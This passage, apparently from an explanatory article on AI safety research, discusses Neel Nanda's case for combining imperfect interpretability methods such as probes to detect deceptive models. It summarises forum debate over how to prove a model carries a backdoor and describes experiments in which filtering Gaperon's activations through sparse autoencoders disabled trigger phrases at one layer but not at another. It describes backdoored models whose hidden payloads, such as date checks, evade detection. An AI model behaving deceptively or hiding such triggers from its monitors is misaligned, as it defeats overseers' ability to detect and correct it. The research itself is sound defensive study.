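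Nanda concludes that developers should combine imperfect methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he considers simple but effective. In his talk on pragmatic interpretability, he explained that by December 2025 his team had given up the goal of understanding models completely and turned to work it could test on current models.

Many of the replies to the May post agreed with him. One commenter added that evidence from inside a model might not convince other people that the model is deceptive. A working trigger avoids this problem because anyone can run the model and see the payload. Another commenter suggested that internal evidence could persuade people if it were clearly out of place, such as reasoning about bioengineering while the model writes a cake recipe. That might expose a payload that leaks into ordinary answers, but a check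 of the date would look much less suspicious.

A third commenter cited deception probes with reported accuracies of 95% to 99%. The reply was that it would be shocking if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models.

The most direct challenge to Nanda's argument came from a commenter who thought nobody would need to prove the absence of deception. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, the commenter argued, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. One commenter responded that existing explanations account for only about 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they address. In another reply, a commenter warned that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that its named features don't explain, for example in the exact values of their coefficients.

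Antoun and colleagues' experiments with Gaperon offer a small test of this proposal. They passed on only the part of a layer's activations that autoencoders trained without the trigger phrases could reconstruct. Doing this at layer 15 largely disabled the triggers, but most of the language switching survived when it was done at layer 26. Running only the part of a model that a dictionary captures can therefore leave a backdoor working.
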